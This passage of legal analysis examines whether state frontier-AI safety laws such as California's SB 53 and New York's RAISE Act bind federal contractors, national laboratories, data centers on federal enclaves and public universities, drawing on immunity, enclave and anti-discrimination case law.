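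At that point the company would need a defense based on the Constitution or federal law. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) might provide one. The father of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that state law on defective designs gives way if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about. The company could argue that a clear secrecy clause should override state law in the same way. But *Boyle* concerned a private claim for damages, and no court has extended it to a state penalty for failing to disclose AI risks.

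Separate rules can reduce duplicate incident reporting. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, although it must still send New York copies of the reports. A reporting clause in one company's contract would not qualify on its own.

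#### A military model that goes on public sale

Now suppose that, a year later, the Defense Department lets the company sell the same model to the public. In SB 1047, the California Legislature kept the developer's duties for any use that was not the subject of a federal contract, even if a federal body had already developed, trained or used the model.

SB 53 has no such sentence, but the result would usually be the same. Its exception applies only where the law conflicts with the contract's terms, and a contract to supply the Pentagon doesn't normally govern sales to anyone else. Immunity wouldn't help the company either, just as it didn't protect Boeing's commercial nuclear work at Santa Susana.

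The missing sentence could still matter if the secrecy clause survived the end of the project, because the company might then keep the original evaluation results out of its public report. California could tell the company to run new evaluations and publish those results, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require a developer to repeat tests it has already done.

The company could also raise a timing argument. California requires the report when a developer deploys "a new frontier model" or a substantially modified version. The company could argue that it deployed the model a year ago, when it delivered it to the Pentagon, and that an unmodified copy isn't new. California would answer that the exception only suspended the duty while the conflict lasted. That answer fits the purpose of the act better, since the public had no report while the Pentagon was the only customer. The company would lose the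 timing argument if it substantially fine-tuned the model before selling it to other customers, because the modified version would need its own report.

### A company's own model on a laboratory machine

A company can also use a federal machine without having a federal customer. In October 2025, the same month it announced Lux at Oak Ridge, the Energy Department announced another partnership, with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle, for machines at Argonne in Illinois. The largest planned machine, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each chip has a peak of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the full machine could pass 10^26 operations in about two weeks at 40 percent of its peak. As at Oak Ridge, private companies would invest in the machines and share their use.

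Suppose a company uses its share of the machine's time to train a commercial chatbot. Its engineers choose the data and launch the run, and the company keeps the weights. Under all three states' definitions, the company is then the developer, not the Energy Department or the laboratory's operator.

The company might claim the immunity that *Goodyear* gives to federally owned facilities. That immunity protects a facility's federal function, however, and selling a chatbot is not one. Even Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the government, had to pay Tennessee's tax, and a company training a commercial chatbot would be doing no government work at all. (The legal status of the land could change the answer, whoever owns the machine.)

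The company's better argument is that the partnership is a federal program. The department gets new computers for less than full price by giving companies computing time in return. If state duties make that time less valuable, fewer companies may agree to these deals. But this is an argument about cost, the kind that failed in *Nwauzor*. That decision doesn't bind courts in Illinois, though the state could make a similar reply based on *North Dakota*.

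The state would have less power over the machine than over the company. Illinois could probably apply its yearly outside audit to the chatbot, but it couldn't order the Energy Department to let the auditor into Argonne or hand over the laboratory's security records. If the department refused, the company could argue that Illinois can't penalize the company for a federal decision. It would have to base that argument on the Constitution, because the Illinois act has no exception for federal contracts.

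SB 53's exception might not help a company in the same position. Companies often arrange to use a laboratory's machines through the laboratory's operator, usually a private company or nonprofit. California could argue that such an agreement is not a contract with a "federal government entity." A company would have a stronger claim to the exception if the Energy Department signed the agreement itself.

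Some projects would mix public and private work. If the department and a company jointly trained a model for materials research, and the company kept the right to sell it, both the company and the laboratory's operator might be developers. A court would probably protect the department's research use from state control but let the state regulate the company's sales. The training run would be harder to divide because the same computation would serve both purposes. No court has decided how much federal purpose a shared project needs before immunity covers it.

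SB 1047 would have raised a further problem by regulating whoever lent out the machine. It defined a computing cluster as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Solstice would have qualified if it had been in California. El Capitan's peak at 16-bit precision is less than half that, but the bill didn't specify a precision, and the machine's chips run faster at lower precision.

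An operator would have had to ask a customer about its business purpose, assess whether it meant to train a covered model and keep records for seven years. A first violation could have carried a penalty of up to $50,000. These would have been ordinary business rules for a commercial cloud company, but at a national laboratory they would have governed how the operator screened the users of a federal machine, which is much closer to the control the Court rejected in *Leslie Miller*.

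## Does it matter that the machine stands on federal land?

Intergovernmental immunity depends largely on whose work a machine is doing, so it would not protect a company that trains a commercial chatbot on a federal computer. The computer's location might still protect the company, because states have given up their power to make law on some federal land. A new state AI statute would ordinarily not apply there, even to a private company working for itself.

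Land under exclusive federal jurisdiction is less common than people tend to assume. The federal government owns most of its land much as a private owner would, so state law can still apply there. Even a large military base may be under state law. The California Attorney General's *Jurisdictional Status of Fort Irwin National Training Center* (2024) advises that Fort Irwin, an Army base in the Mojave Desert, is not under exclusive federal jurisdiction. The question had come up in a lawsuit against the contractor Peraton, and the appeal ended without a ruling.

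### Owning land and making law for it

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress exclusive power to legislate for places it buys, with the consent of the state's legislature, for forts, arsenals and "other needful buildings." A state can also cede (hand over) this power after the government already owns the land. Either way, it can keep some powers for itself. The Interdepartmental Committee, a group of federal agencies formed in 1954 to sort out the resulting confusion, used four categories:

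| Jurisdiction | Who makes the law | Would a new state AI law bind a private company there? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | The United States | Ordinarily no |
| Partial | The United States, except for powers the state kept | Only if the state kept a power that covers it |
| Concurrent | Both | Yes |
| Proprietary | The state, although federal law still prevails in a conflict | Yes |

"Federal enclave" usually means land in the first category. On the other kinds of land, intergovernmental immunity still protects the government's own operations.

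A state's offer of jurisdiction takes effect only if the United States accepts it. Courts used to presume acceptance of any offer that benefited the United States. Since February 1940, a federal statute has required an authorized official to accept formally, usually by notifying the governor. Otherwise, courts must conclude that the government did not accept. In *Adams v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a federal court could not try three soldiers for a rape at an Army camp in Louisiana because no official had given the notice.

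### Old state laws stay and new ones don't

*James Stewart & Co. v. Sadrakula* (1940) arose after a worker fell to his death while a private company was building a post office in New York City. His estate relied on a state rule requiring builders to lay planks over open steel beams. The company argued that New York no longer had jurisdiction over the site.

The Supreme Court ruled for the estate. When a state gives up jurisdiction over land, its existing laws stay in force there as federal law unless they conflict with federal policy or Congress replaces them. Otherwise the land would have no rules on matters such as contracts and injuries. But the Court added that statutes the state passes later do not become part of the law there.

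*Paul v. United States* (1963) refined this rule. California wanted to enforce its minimum milk prices on sales to three military installations. Federal purchasing law prevented the state from applying them to milk the military bought with money from Congress. For milk that went to clubs and shops that had their own funds, the answer depended on whether California had controlled milk prices when the United States acquired each site. If it had, the state could enforce its current prices, even though it had since updated them under the same basic scheme.

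New York could not use *Paul* to enforce the RAISE Act on land it ceded in 1933, because the state had no scheme for regulating AI developers in 1933 that the Act could update. Older state law would still apply, so a customer could probably sue for fraud under the common law as it stood in 1933 if, for example, a company lied to them about its model's safety.

Congress can also allow newer state laws to apply on federal enclaves, as it did for workers' compensation in 1936 and later for income and sales taxes. The Assimilative Crimes Act makes conduct on an enclave a federal offense if current state law treats it as a crime and no federal statute already punishes it. It doesn't cover violations of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because their penalties are civil.

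### Brookhaven is an enclave, but Livermore is less certain

Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, has the clearest record of any laboratory in a state with a frontier AI law. Daniel Schiappa, a technician there, lost his job in 2003 after about 22 years. He sued the private company that ran the laboratory, alleging, among other things, age and disability discrimination under New York's Human Rights Law.

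In *Schiappa v. Brookhaven Science Associates, LLC* (2005), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York dismissed the state claims. New York had transferred jurisdiction over the site to the federal government in a deed of July 17, 1933, keeping only the power to serve legal papers and carry out court orders. The state's Human Rights Law dated from 1945, twelve years after the transfer, so it did not apply at the site. Schiappa did not dispute that the site was a federal enclave, so the judge had to decide only how much power New York had kept.

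A second judge of that court agreed in *Hooda v. Brookhaven National Laboratory et al* (2009) and noted three earlier rulings with the same result. These are all trial court decisions, which do not bind other judges. But if they are right that a 1945 law does not apply at Brookhaven, the RAISE Act does not apply there either. The laboratory's operator could use this defense even for work with no federal purpose.

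The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-206* (1961) gave back the United States' exclusive jurisdiction over land "within the boundaries of the Commission's Livermore site." The return took effect only if California accepted it, so the act alone doesn't prove that state law applies there today.

It also does not cover the whole site. The boundaries in the act enclose about 680 acres, while the California Water Boards put the main site at about 800. The remaining land could have a different status. To find out whether SB 53 applied to its computer at Livermore, a company would need the deed for the parcel where the computer stands, along with any record that the federal government accepted jurisdiction over it and any record that California accepted the return of that jurisdiction.

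If California did accept, SB 53 could apply to a company's commercial training run on the returned land. But the laboratory's operator would keep its immunity for the weapons program, because Congress gave back the power to make law for the land without clearly authorizing California to regulate the federal work on it.

NASA's Ames center has a similar puzzle. It now manages Moffett Field, where the Supreme Court found exclusive federal jurisdiction in a 1943 case about milk. That ruling does not settle the status of the separate parcels under the center's buildings. (At Berkeley Lab, the University of California owns much of the land, so federal ownership can't be assumed at all.)

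No single up-to-date list answers these questions. The GSA, which manages federal property, compiled a national inventory that a House committee reproduced in 2019, but the inventory shows jurisdiction as of June 30, 1962. A state may have taken jurisdiction back since then, and the federal government has bought more land.

### Private data centers on Energy Department land

In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 of its sites as suitable for AI data centers. Private companies would lease the land and pay for the buildings, so these projects would test the enclave rule more cleanly than a shared machine inside a laboratory would.

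The largest is near Piketon, Ohio, at the uranium plant where Esto Miller fell from his scaffold. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, announced a 10-gigawatt campus there in March 2026. OpenAI has since agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of it for 20 years, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028.

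The first buildings may not stand on federal land. Forster reports that SB Energy's permit applications identify a little over 1,000 acres of private property around the old plant. Ohio law applies to a data center on that property as it would to any other.

Pike County (2026) published proposed terms on November 18 for a campus of up to 17 buildings "at and around" the site, with OpenAI as the tenant. The county is seeking public comments and has no final agreement with SB Energy. The terms would exempt each building from real property tax for 15 years in return for payments that could total $1.5 billion. States generally can't tax private property on an enclave, so a company would have little reason to pay for an exemption there. The offer therefore suggests that both sides expect Ohio law to cover at least part of the campus, though that part might be only the private parcels.

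The Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky, with construction due to finish in 2031. The power agreement still needs approval from Kentucky's Public Service Commission, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). A state regulator can therefore affect a project on federal land through the utilities that serve it, whatever the status of the land.

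Two other projects are less advanced. In July 2026 the department's nuclear weapons agency chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). In August, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had turned down the proposals it received for Oak Ridge, at least for now, to concentrate on Piketon and Paducah.

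The government built the plants at Piketon, Ohio; Paducah, Kentucky; and Savannah River, South Carolina, in the 1950s. Land it acquired for them after the 1940 rule took effect is a federal enclave only if a federal official formally accepted jurisdiction. None of the three states has a frontier AI law, so for now enclave status matters more for taxes and workplace claims than for AI safety duties.

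Leasing land in a federal enclave to a private company doesn't necessarily end its enclave status. Southern California Edison's San Onofre nuclear plant sold commercial power from land on a Marine base, and a federal judge still treated the site as an enclave in *Stiefel v. Bechtel*. Bechtel, a contractor to the utility, had laid off James Stiefel from his job at the plant in 2006. The judge dismissed his claims under two sections of California's Labor Code that protect workers who complain about unsafe conditions or refuse to work in them.

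But the terms of the cession can change that result. Under *N.Y. State Law Section 28*, federal jurisdiction over certain tracts lasts only while the land is "used and occupied for the purposes of cession," unless the state consents to another use. The Supreme Court applied a similar condition in *Palmer v. Barrett* (1896), where New York regained jurisdiction over part of the Brooklyn Navy Yard after the Navy leased it to the city for a public market. A commercial data center on land with such a condition could bring state law back in the same way. The part of Brookhaven's deed that the judge quoted in *Schiappa* contains no such condition.

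### Does the company escape along with the machine?

Suppose a company headquartered in Manhattan leases land at Brookhaven, builds a data center there and trains a frontier model. It sells the model to New Yorkers as a chatbot.

The enclave would do very little to protect this company from the act. New York's amended RAISE Act puts the duties on the developer and covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State." Selling the chatbot to customers in Manhattan is deployment in the state. If engineers at headquarters also design the model or launch the training run remotely, part of the development happens there too. Any one of these links is enough, so the act would apply even if New York had no power over the data center.

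Brookhaven is probably "in New York State" under the act, though the company might argue otherwise. In *Howard v. Commissioners of the Sinking Fund* (1953), the Supreme Court let Louisville annex a federal ordnance plant because an enclave remains part of the state around it. New York can't regulate the data center because it surrendered legislative power over the land in 1933, but it kept that power over Manhattan.

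The other 1943 milk case gives the company a better argument. In *Pacific Coast Dairy v. Department of Agriculture* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled against California over milk sales at Moffett Field, where the state had not kept jurisdiction. The same day, it let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum price at an army camp where that state had kept jurisdiction. California had tried to revoke a dairy's license for selling to the Army below the minimum price. The state pointed out that the dairy handled the milk on ordinary California land before delivering it, but the Court saw the revocation as a way of punishing a sale that was lawful where it took place.

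By the same reasoning, New York shouldn't be able to penalize the company merely for how it trained a model at Brookhaven. The duty to publish a transparency report is easier to defend, because the report describes a product on sale to New Yorkers and the company can publish it from Manhattan. The duty to obey its own safety framework is harder to defend, because the framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights. If the company broke a promise about locks and access at the data center, the Attorney General would be seeking a penalty for conduct on the enclave. New York could answer that it was enforcing a public promise by a company that does business in the state. No court has decided between these arguments.

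For a machine in another state, the company would rely on different limits on state power. New York can't regulate an Ohio data center as such, but it has considerable power over sales within its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, including pork from farms in other states. A model that OpenAI trained at Piketon and offered in New York would fall within the RAISE Act's wording whether or not the data center stood on federal land.

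SB 53 has no territorial clause, so a company could invoke the presumption that California law does not apply outside the state. But if staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters write the safety framework and decide when to release a model, California can argue that it is regulating conduct within the state, wherever the chips are. That argument would be weaker against a Texas company that trained and used a model entirely on a federal enclave in California.

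The enclave could matter more to an employee. If a company fired a safety engineer who worked at a data center on a California enclave, it would cite *Stiefel* to block a claim under SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are also in the Labor Code. The engineer might reply that managers in San Francisco made the decision, but courts in enclave cases often look to where the employee worked. California could therefore require the company to have a safety framework for the model, while the engineer could not bring a retaliation claim under California law.

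## What changes when a public university runs the laboratory or owns the machine?

The University of California is part of the state, but it also runs a federal laboratory. If the university's employees trained a frontier model, California would have to enforce SB 53 against its own university. The university's defenses would depend on whether those employees were working for the Energy Department or for the university.

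The university has four roles that matter here:

| Role | Who runs the computers | Who owns them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of Berkeley Lab | The university, under a federal contract | Mainly the Energy Department |
| Partner at Livermore and Los Alamos | Companies in which the university is a partner | The federal government |
| Owner of campus machines | The university | The university |
| Intended home of CalCompute, a planned public cluster | The university, if possible | Probably the university or another state body |

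Berkeley is the only national laboratory the university still runs directly. The Regents, the university's governing board, hold the contract in their own name. The Energy Department extended it for five years from June 2025, according to the University of California. The private operator's contract at Livermore runs until September 2031. At Los Alamos, the university shares the operating company with the Texas A&M University System and the nonprofit Battelle.

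A private company doesn't normally become part of the state just because a state university is one of its partners, so the operators of Livermore and Los Alamos would probably have to rely on the same arguments as any other private operator.

### Who owns Berkeley Lab?

The federal government owns most of Berkeley Lab's buildings but not its land, although the laboratory's *Financial accountability and transparency* describes it as government-owned. The Regents own 1,232 acres in the hills east of San Francisco Bay, and the laboratory occupies 202 of them, according to the University of California's *Notice of Preparation of a Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2024). The university leases parcels to the Energy Department, which owns the major buildings on them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2024) lists one parcel's lease as running from December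 2023 to December 2073.

The Regents own at least one of the buildings, Chu Hall, according to the University of California's *Consolidated Capital Report* (2025). Wang Hall matters more for AI because it houses NERSC, the department's supercomputing center at Berkeley. ExecutiveGov reported that the university funded the $143 million building, but that doesn't prove ownership, so a court would need to see the deed or lease.

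NERSC's current machine, Perlmutter, has about 7,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It would need nearly a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations, even at its full 16-bit speed. The department has said that Perlmutter's successor, Doudna, will deliver more than ten times its performance. If that held for AI training, Doudna could reach the threshold in under two months at full speed.

The leases alone don't make Berkeley Lab a federal enclave, so the university would probably need to argue in its defense that it was doing the federal government's work.

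### Can a state university use federal immunity against its own state?

Suppose the Energy Department assigns Berkeley Lab to train a frontier model for materials science under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up research with AI. University employees write the code and run the job on the department's supercomputer. The university's contract requires it to carry out the missions the department assigns, and in July 2026 the department modified the contract to add a clause about a Genesis Mission funding program.

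The university could make the same argument as Livermore's operator, because the reasoning in *Goodyear* did not depend on the kind of contractor running the federal facility. It would be odd if the department lost that protection by hiring a state university instead of Bechtel. The Regents' ownership of the land shouldn't matter either, since the department leased its research area at Santa Susana from Boeing and still won in *Movassaghi*.

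California could reply that it is only giving orders to part of itself, not regulating the federal government. States have broad power over their own agencies, and the Energy Department knew that when it hired one. This argument would be strongest if California told the university not to bid for the next contract, because nobody has to work for the department. But once the university has taken the job, a state order about how to test the model controls federal work just as much as the same order to a company would. A court would therefore probably protect the training run from such an order, although no court appears to have decided whether a state university can use federal immunity against its own state.

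The university might also have trouble raising the argument in federal court. In *City of South Lake Tahoe v. California Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (1980), the Ninth Circuit held that a city could not sue in federal court to challenge its own state's laws under the federal Constitution. A court might apply that rule to the university, although Ninth Circuit judges have since criticized it. The rule concerns public bodies that bring lawsuits, so it may not stop the university from raising the argument as a defense. The United States could avoid the problem by suing California in its own name, as it did over police identification.

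#### What the Berkeley contract adds

Berkeley does open, unclassified research, so it has weaker grounds for secrecy than Livermore. The public affairs clause in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231* does not limit the university's right to publicize its scientific results. The university would therefore struggle to use SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts to avoid publishing a safety framework, even though the university, as the developer, contracts directly with a federal department.

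The contract also requires the university to accept state regulators' notices of violation in its own name. California could cite this as a sign that the department expects the state to enforce its laws at the laboratory. But the university must accept the notices "without regard to liability," so accepting one doesn't concede that the law applies.

The university already follows some California law at the laboratory because it is a state body. It reviewed the laboratory's long-range development plan under California's environmental review law, even though the plan covers federally owned buildings. This was a limited concession because the plan guides the use of the university's own land but doesn't require any construction. The pace of construction depends on funding and the department's priorities.

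Berkeley Lab's lawyers divide its records in a similar way. They say that records belonging to the Regents fall under California's Public Records Act, while the rest belong to the department and fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act. A court could likewise let California regulate an AI model the university trained for itself but not one it trained for the department, even if the same engineers built both.

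### The physicist without a clearance

The university ran Livermore directly until 2007, and a hiring dispute from that period reached the Supreme Court. A New York physicist, whom the court papers call John Doe, said the university had agreed to hire him at the laboratory. It then refused to hire him because it had decided he couldn't get the required security clearance from the Energy Department. He sued in federal court for breach of contract.

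The Eleventh Amendment generally prevents private people from suing a state in federal court without its consent. The trial judge applied it to the university because earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had treated the university as "an arm of the state." The Ninth Circuit revived the claim, reasoning that the state's money was not at risk because the department had promised to pay any judgment arising from the laboratory's work.

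In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the university. Justice Stevens explained that the university's legal liability mattered, not whether someone else would reimburse it. He compared the department's promise to insurance. California would not lose its immunity as a state by insuring itself against claims from pedestrians who stumbled on the State Capitol steps.

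Doe also asked the justices to reconsider whether the university was an arm of the state, given how little direct control elected officials had over it. The justices did not decide that question. They also did not consider whether California could regulate the laboratory, because Doe wanted compensation for a broken promise and no state regulator was involved.

*Doe* wouldn't protect the university from California's Attorney General, who could sue in state court, where the Eleventh Amendment doesn't apply. But if a safety researcher at Berkeley Lab sued the university in federal court under SB 53's whistleblower rules, the university could cite *Doe* in asking the judge to dismiss the case, even if the Energy Department had agreed to cover the cost. Livermore's current operator, a private company, probably couldn't do the same.

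The researcher might do better in state court but would face other obstacles there. In *Miklosy v. Regents of the University of California* (2008), two former Livermore employees said the university had retaliated against them for reporting problems with a project related to nuclear weapons. The California Supreme Court held that they couldn't sue for damages under the state's whistleblower act because the university had reviewed and rejected their complaints on time. The legislature relaxed that rule two years later. The court decided the case under California law, which suggests that state law can govern at least some employment disputes at a federal laboratory.

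### When the university trains a model for itself

If university researchers train a frontier model for their own project and let outside companies use it, they are not doing federal work, so the Supremacy Clause gives them no immunity. The university would instead have to argue that it isn't a "person" under SB 53 or that California's constitution protects it from the act.

The argument about "person" could go either way. Under *Wells*, courts presume that the word covers public bodies unless including them would infringe their sovereign powers or the legislature meant to leave them out. The university could argue that teaching and research are sovereign functions, much as the *Wells* court said of educating children. California could answer that publishing a safety framework takes nothing away from students, and that supplying a model to companies looks more like a business than a government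 function.

Both sides could also cite the act's findings. The California Legislature credited the state's lead in AI to its companies and its "remarkable public and private universities," so lawmakers knew that universities work on AI. But the findings on disclosure focus on industry. The answer for the university would have been much clearer under SB 1047's list of nongovernmental persons.

If the university is a "person," it meets the revenue test, because its hospitals alone take in far more than $500 million a year. The state also gave it about $4.9 billion in the 2024 budget, according to the University of California's *Annual SGR Year-End Briefing* (2024), but the university would meet the test even if that appropriation didn't count as revenue.

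### The university's independence under California's constitution

Article IX, section 9 of California's constitution gives the Regents "full powers of organization and government" over the University of California. The legislature therefore can't manage it like an ordinary state agency, and bills often "request" that the university do what they require of others. A 2024 student debt bill, for example, would have required an annual report from other institutions but only requested one from the university.

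The legislature still has some control. The constitution lets it protect the security of the university's funds, enforce the terms of endowments and set competitive bidding rules for construction, purchases and property sales. In *San Francisco Labor Council v. Regents of the University of California* (1980), the California Supreme Court described three broader exceptions:

- The legislature decides how much state money the university receives.
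- General laws that protect the public's health, safety or welfare, and that bind private people and companies, can bind the university too. Workers' compensation is one example.
- Laws aimed at public agencies can apply if they deal with a statewide concern and not with the university's internal affairs.

In that case, the court struck down a law requiring the university to pay certain employees at least the prevailing local wage, because the law fit none of these exceptions. In *Gomez v. Regents of the University of California* (2021), a state appeals court held that even California's general minimum wage law did not bind the university, because pay is an internal matter. In 2024, lawmakers proposed constitutional amendments to bring the university's employees under some state labor standards. The university opposed the amendments, which stalled in the Senate.

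SB 53 fits best within the exception for general health and safety laws, because it applies to private companies and is meant to reduce the risk of mass deaths and enormous damage. The university would cite *Gomez* in response, since minimum wage laws also bind private employers and protect the public.

A court might not treat all of the act's duties alike. A report about a model that outside companies use has little to do with the university's internal affairs. But the safety framework must also cover extensive internal use of a model, which could affect how professors conduct research. The university would have a stronger claim to independence from that requirement, and perhaps from SB 53's rules on how employers investigate staff complaints. No court has considered how Article IX applies to an AI law.

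### CalCompute and New York's exemptions

SB 53 also contains a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give more people access to AI computing. A 14-member consortium must make reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California. California first considered the idea in SB 1047, which at one stage assigned CalCompute to the state's Department of Technology. Senator Wiener then agreed to work on moving it to the university system, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The university took no position on that bill but gave Wiener's office feedback about possibly hosting the cluster.

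The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, but this part of SB 53 takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The report must estimate the cost of building the cluster and recommend who should be able to use it.

If a startup trained a frontier model on CalCompute, the startup would be the developer, because SB 53 puts no duties on whoever hosts the computing. If the university's own researchers trained the model, a court would have to decide whether the university was a "person." SB 53 exempts neither the university nor CalCompute. The university could argue that lawmakers saw no need to exempt a public body, but California could reply that lawmakers could have written an exemption if they wanted one, as New York's did.

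New York's amended RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they engage in academic research regarding AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that shares a state-backed computing center in Buffalo, along with its associated institute. Empire AI's exemption is not limited to academic research.

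| | University of California under SB 53 | New York university under the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is a public university a "person"? | Unclear | Probably not, because the definition covers nongovernmental bodies |
| Is a private university a "person"? | Yes | Yes, but exempt for academic research on AI models |
| Does the act exempt the state's shared research cluster? | No exemption for CalCompute | Yes, for Empire AI |

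A private university such as Columbia could stay within New York's exemption for longer by waiting to sell a model. If Columbia trained a frontier model to study how such models behave, the act wouldn't apply to that research. If it later licensed the model to a bank, New York could argue that the licensing was business, not academic research. The act doesn't define "academic research," so a court would have to decide where the research ended. It would also have to decide whether a biologist who trains a model to study proteins is doing research "regarding artificial intelligence models" or only using one.

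The exemption matters less to New York's public universities, which are probably outside the definition of "person". It doesn't help a private university in another state. If Stanford offered a frontier model to New Yorkers, the RAISE Act could apply to it, even though Columbia would be exempt for similar research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53 has no academic exemption, so Stanford would not be exempt at home either. Federal contractors could also cite New York's preference for its own institutions to argue that the act is discriminatory.

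### A federal grant doesn't make a machine federal

The federal government funds many university machines. One is DeltaAI, a National Science Foundation project at the University of Illinois, which has about 600 Nvidia chips and serves researchers across the country.

The Energy Department hires the university to run a federal laboratory at Berkeley and carry out federal missions, whereas the foundation's research grants help a university do its own work for a public purpose. Under general federal grant rules, a university that buys equipment with grant money normally owns it, although it may have to use it for the funded project and follow other conditions.

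*Forsham v. Harris* (1980) supports treating the two arrangements differently. Private doctors had studied diabetes treatments with federal grants, and critics sought the raw data under the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court held that federal funding alone did not make the data federal records. It reasoned that a grant doesn't generally turn the recipient's acts into government acts unless the government supervises the work in detail, almost day by day.

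The reasoning in *Forsham* fits here, although the case wasn't about intergovernmental immunity. If professors at Illinois trained their own model on DeltaAI, the grant alone wouldn't make the training a federal function. But NASA could still claim immunity for its own work if its staff used the machine to train a model for the agency. Illinois's frontier AI law, like New York's, probably doesn't cover a public university in either case.

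Grant conditions could still matter under SB 53. A federal agency might fund a model at a private California university on the condition that the university keep certain test results secret. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a "contract" with a federal body, and the university would argue that a grant agreement is a contract. It could cite *Department of Education v. California* (2025), an emergency order in which the Supreme Court treated a dispute over canceled education grants as likely a contract claim. That order concerned which court should hear the dispute, so it wouldn't settle what California's legislature meant by "contract."

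### Suing another state's university

Suppose the University of Texas at Austin trains a frontier model and publishes the weights, and thousands of Californians download them. California might argue that SB 53 applies because the act has no territorial limit. Even if it does apply, California would have trouble suing the university.

The main obstacle is a Supreme Court case about Gilbert Hyatt, an inventor who said he had moved from California to Nevada in 1991. California's Franchise Tax Board thought he had moved later and claimed more than $10 million in taxes, penalties and interest. Hyatt sued the board in Nevada's courts, accusing it of fraud and of invading his privacy during its audit. A jury awarded him almost $500 million, which later rulings cut to $50,000.

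In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Nevada's courts could not hear the case without California's consent. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Constitution preserves each state's immunity from private suits in another state's courts. The decision overruled *Nevada v. Hall* (1979), which had allowed such suits.

A safety researcher at a Texas public university might work remotely from San Diego and want to sue the university in California under SB 53's whistleblower rules. Under *Hyatt*, the researcher would need Texas's consent if the university counts as an arm of Texas.

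The holding doesn't directly cover a suit by California's Attorney General, because that wouldn't be a private suit. But the Court reasoned that states are equals and can't force one another into their own courts, and that reasoning applies at least as well to a suit brought by a state. A federal statute also gives the Supreme Court exclusive jurisdiction over lawsuits between states. California would therefore probably have to ask the Supreme Court to hear its claim, and the justices accept few such cases.

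Federal law determines whether a university is an arm of its state, but under *Doe*, courts must consider how state law defines the institution. Most state universities qualify as arms of the state. A separate company that a university created to sell its model might not, particularly if the state wasn't liable for the company's debts.

The university's immunity also wouldn't protect private companies that build on its work. If a company in San Francisco fine-tuned the Texas model enough to become a frontier developer itself, California could enforce SB 53 against that company in its own courts.

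## Can a state exempt its own institutions and still bind federal contractors?

New York's exemptions for its universities and for Empire AI might give a federal contractor a defense that it wouldn't have in California. Intergovernmental immunity also forbids states from discriminating against those who deal with the federal government, unless a real difference justifies the unequal treatment. A contractor can use this rule even if the burden is small and no court would consider the contractor part of the government.

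Much depends on who counts as comparable. The RAISE Act treats a national laboratory's operator the same as Google but worse than Columbia University.

### An ammonia plant and two pensions

Phillips Chemical made ammonia at a Texas plant that it leased from the federal government for more than $1 million a year. In 1954 the local school district billed the company for six years of tax on the property's full value. Texas also taxed businesses that leased land from the state, but on easier terms, and not at all if the state could end the lease when it sold the property. Phillips's lease gave the federal government that same right, so the company would have owed nothing if it had leased from Texas.

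In the Supreme Court case *Phillips Chemical Co. v. Dumas Independent School District* (1960), the school district argued that courts should uphold the difference in tax treatment if they could think of any reasonable basis for it, the lenient test that usually applies when a state classifies its own taxpayers. Chief Justice Earl Warren required more because federal interests were at stake. He wrote that Texas had to treat those who dealt with the federal government "as well as it treats those with whom it deals itself." Wanting to make state land easier to lease didn't justify the tax.

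Paul Davis, a retired federal employee, challenged Michigan's income tax, which exempted the pensions of state and local retirees but taxed federal ones. Michigan argued that the exemption helped it recruit good employees and that its pensions were less generous than federal pensions.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Davis in *Davis v. Michigan Department of the Treasury* (1989). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Michigan's reason for favoring its own retirees was irrelevant and that only significant differences between state and federal retirees could justify the exemption. If Michigan had wanted to help people with small pensions, it could have exempted all small pensions, regardless of who paid them.

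West Virginia tried a narrower exemption, covering only the pensions of certain retired police officers, firefighters and deputy sheriffs. It taxed most other state retirees and all federal ones, including James Dawson, a retired US marshal. The state pointed out that it treated Dawson no worse than most of its own former employees.

In *Dawson v. Steager* (2019), a unanimous Court found that comparison irrelevant. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the question was whether Dawson resembled the people who received the benefit, not the people who didn't. The answer depends on how the state defines the favored group. West Virginia had defined it by occupation, and a marshal's job was much like a state police officer's. If the state had instead exempted everyone over a certain age, Dawson would have had to be over that age to count as similar.

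*Davis* and *Dawson* both relied on a federal statute about taxing government employees' pay. But Justice Kennedy's opinion for the Court in *Davis* held that the statute's ban on discrimination matches the constitutional rule, and the Court later cited *Dawson* in a constitutional case that did not involve taxes.

### Sick workers at Hanford

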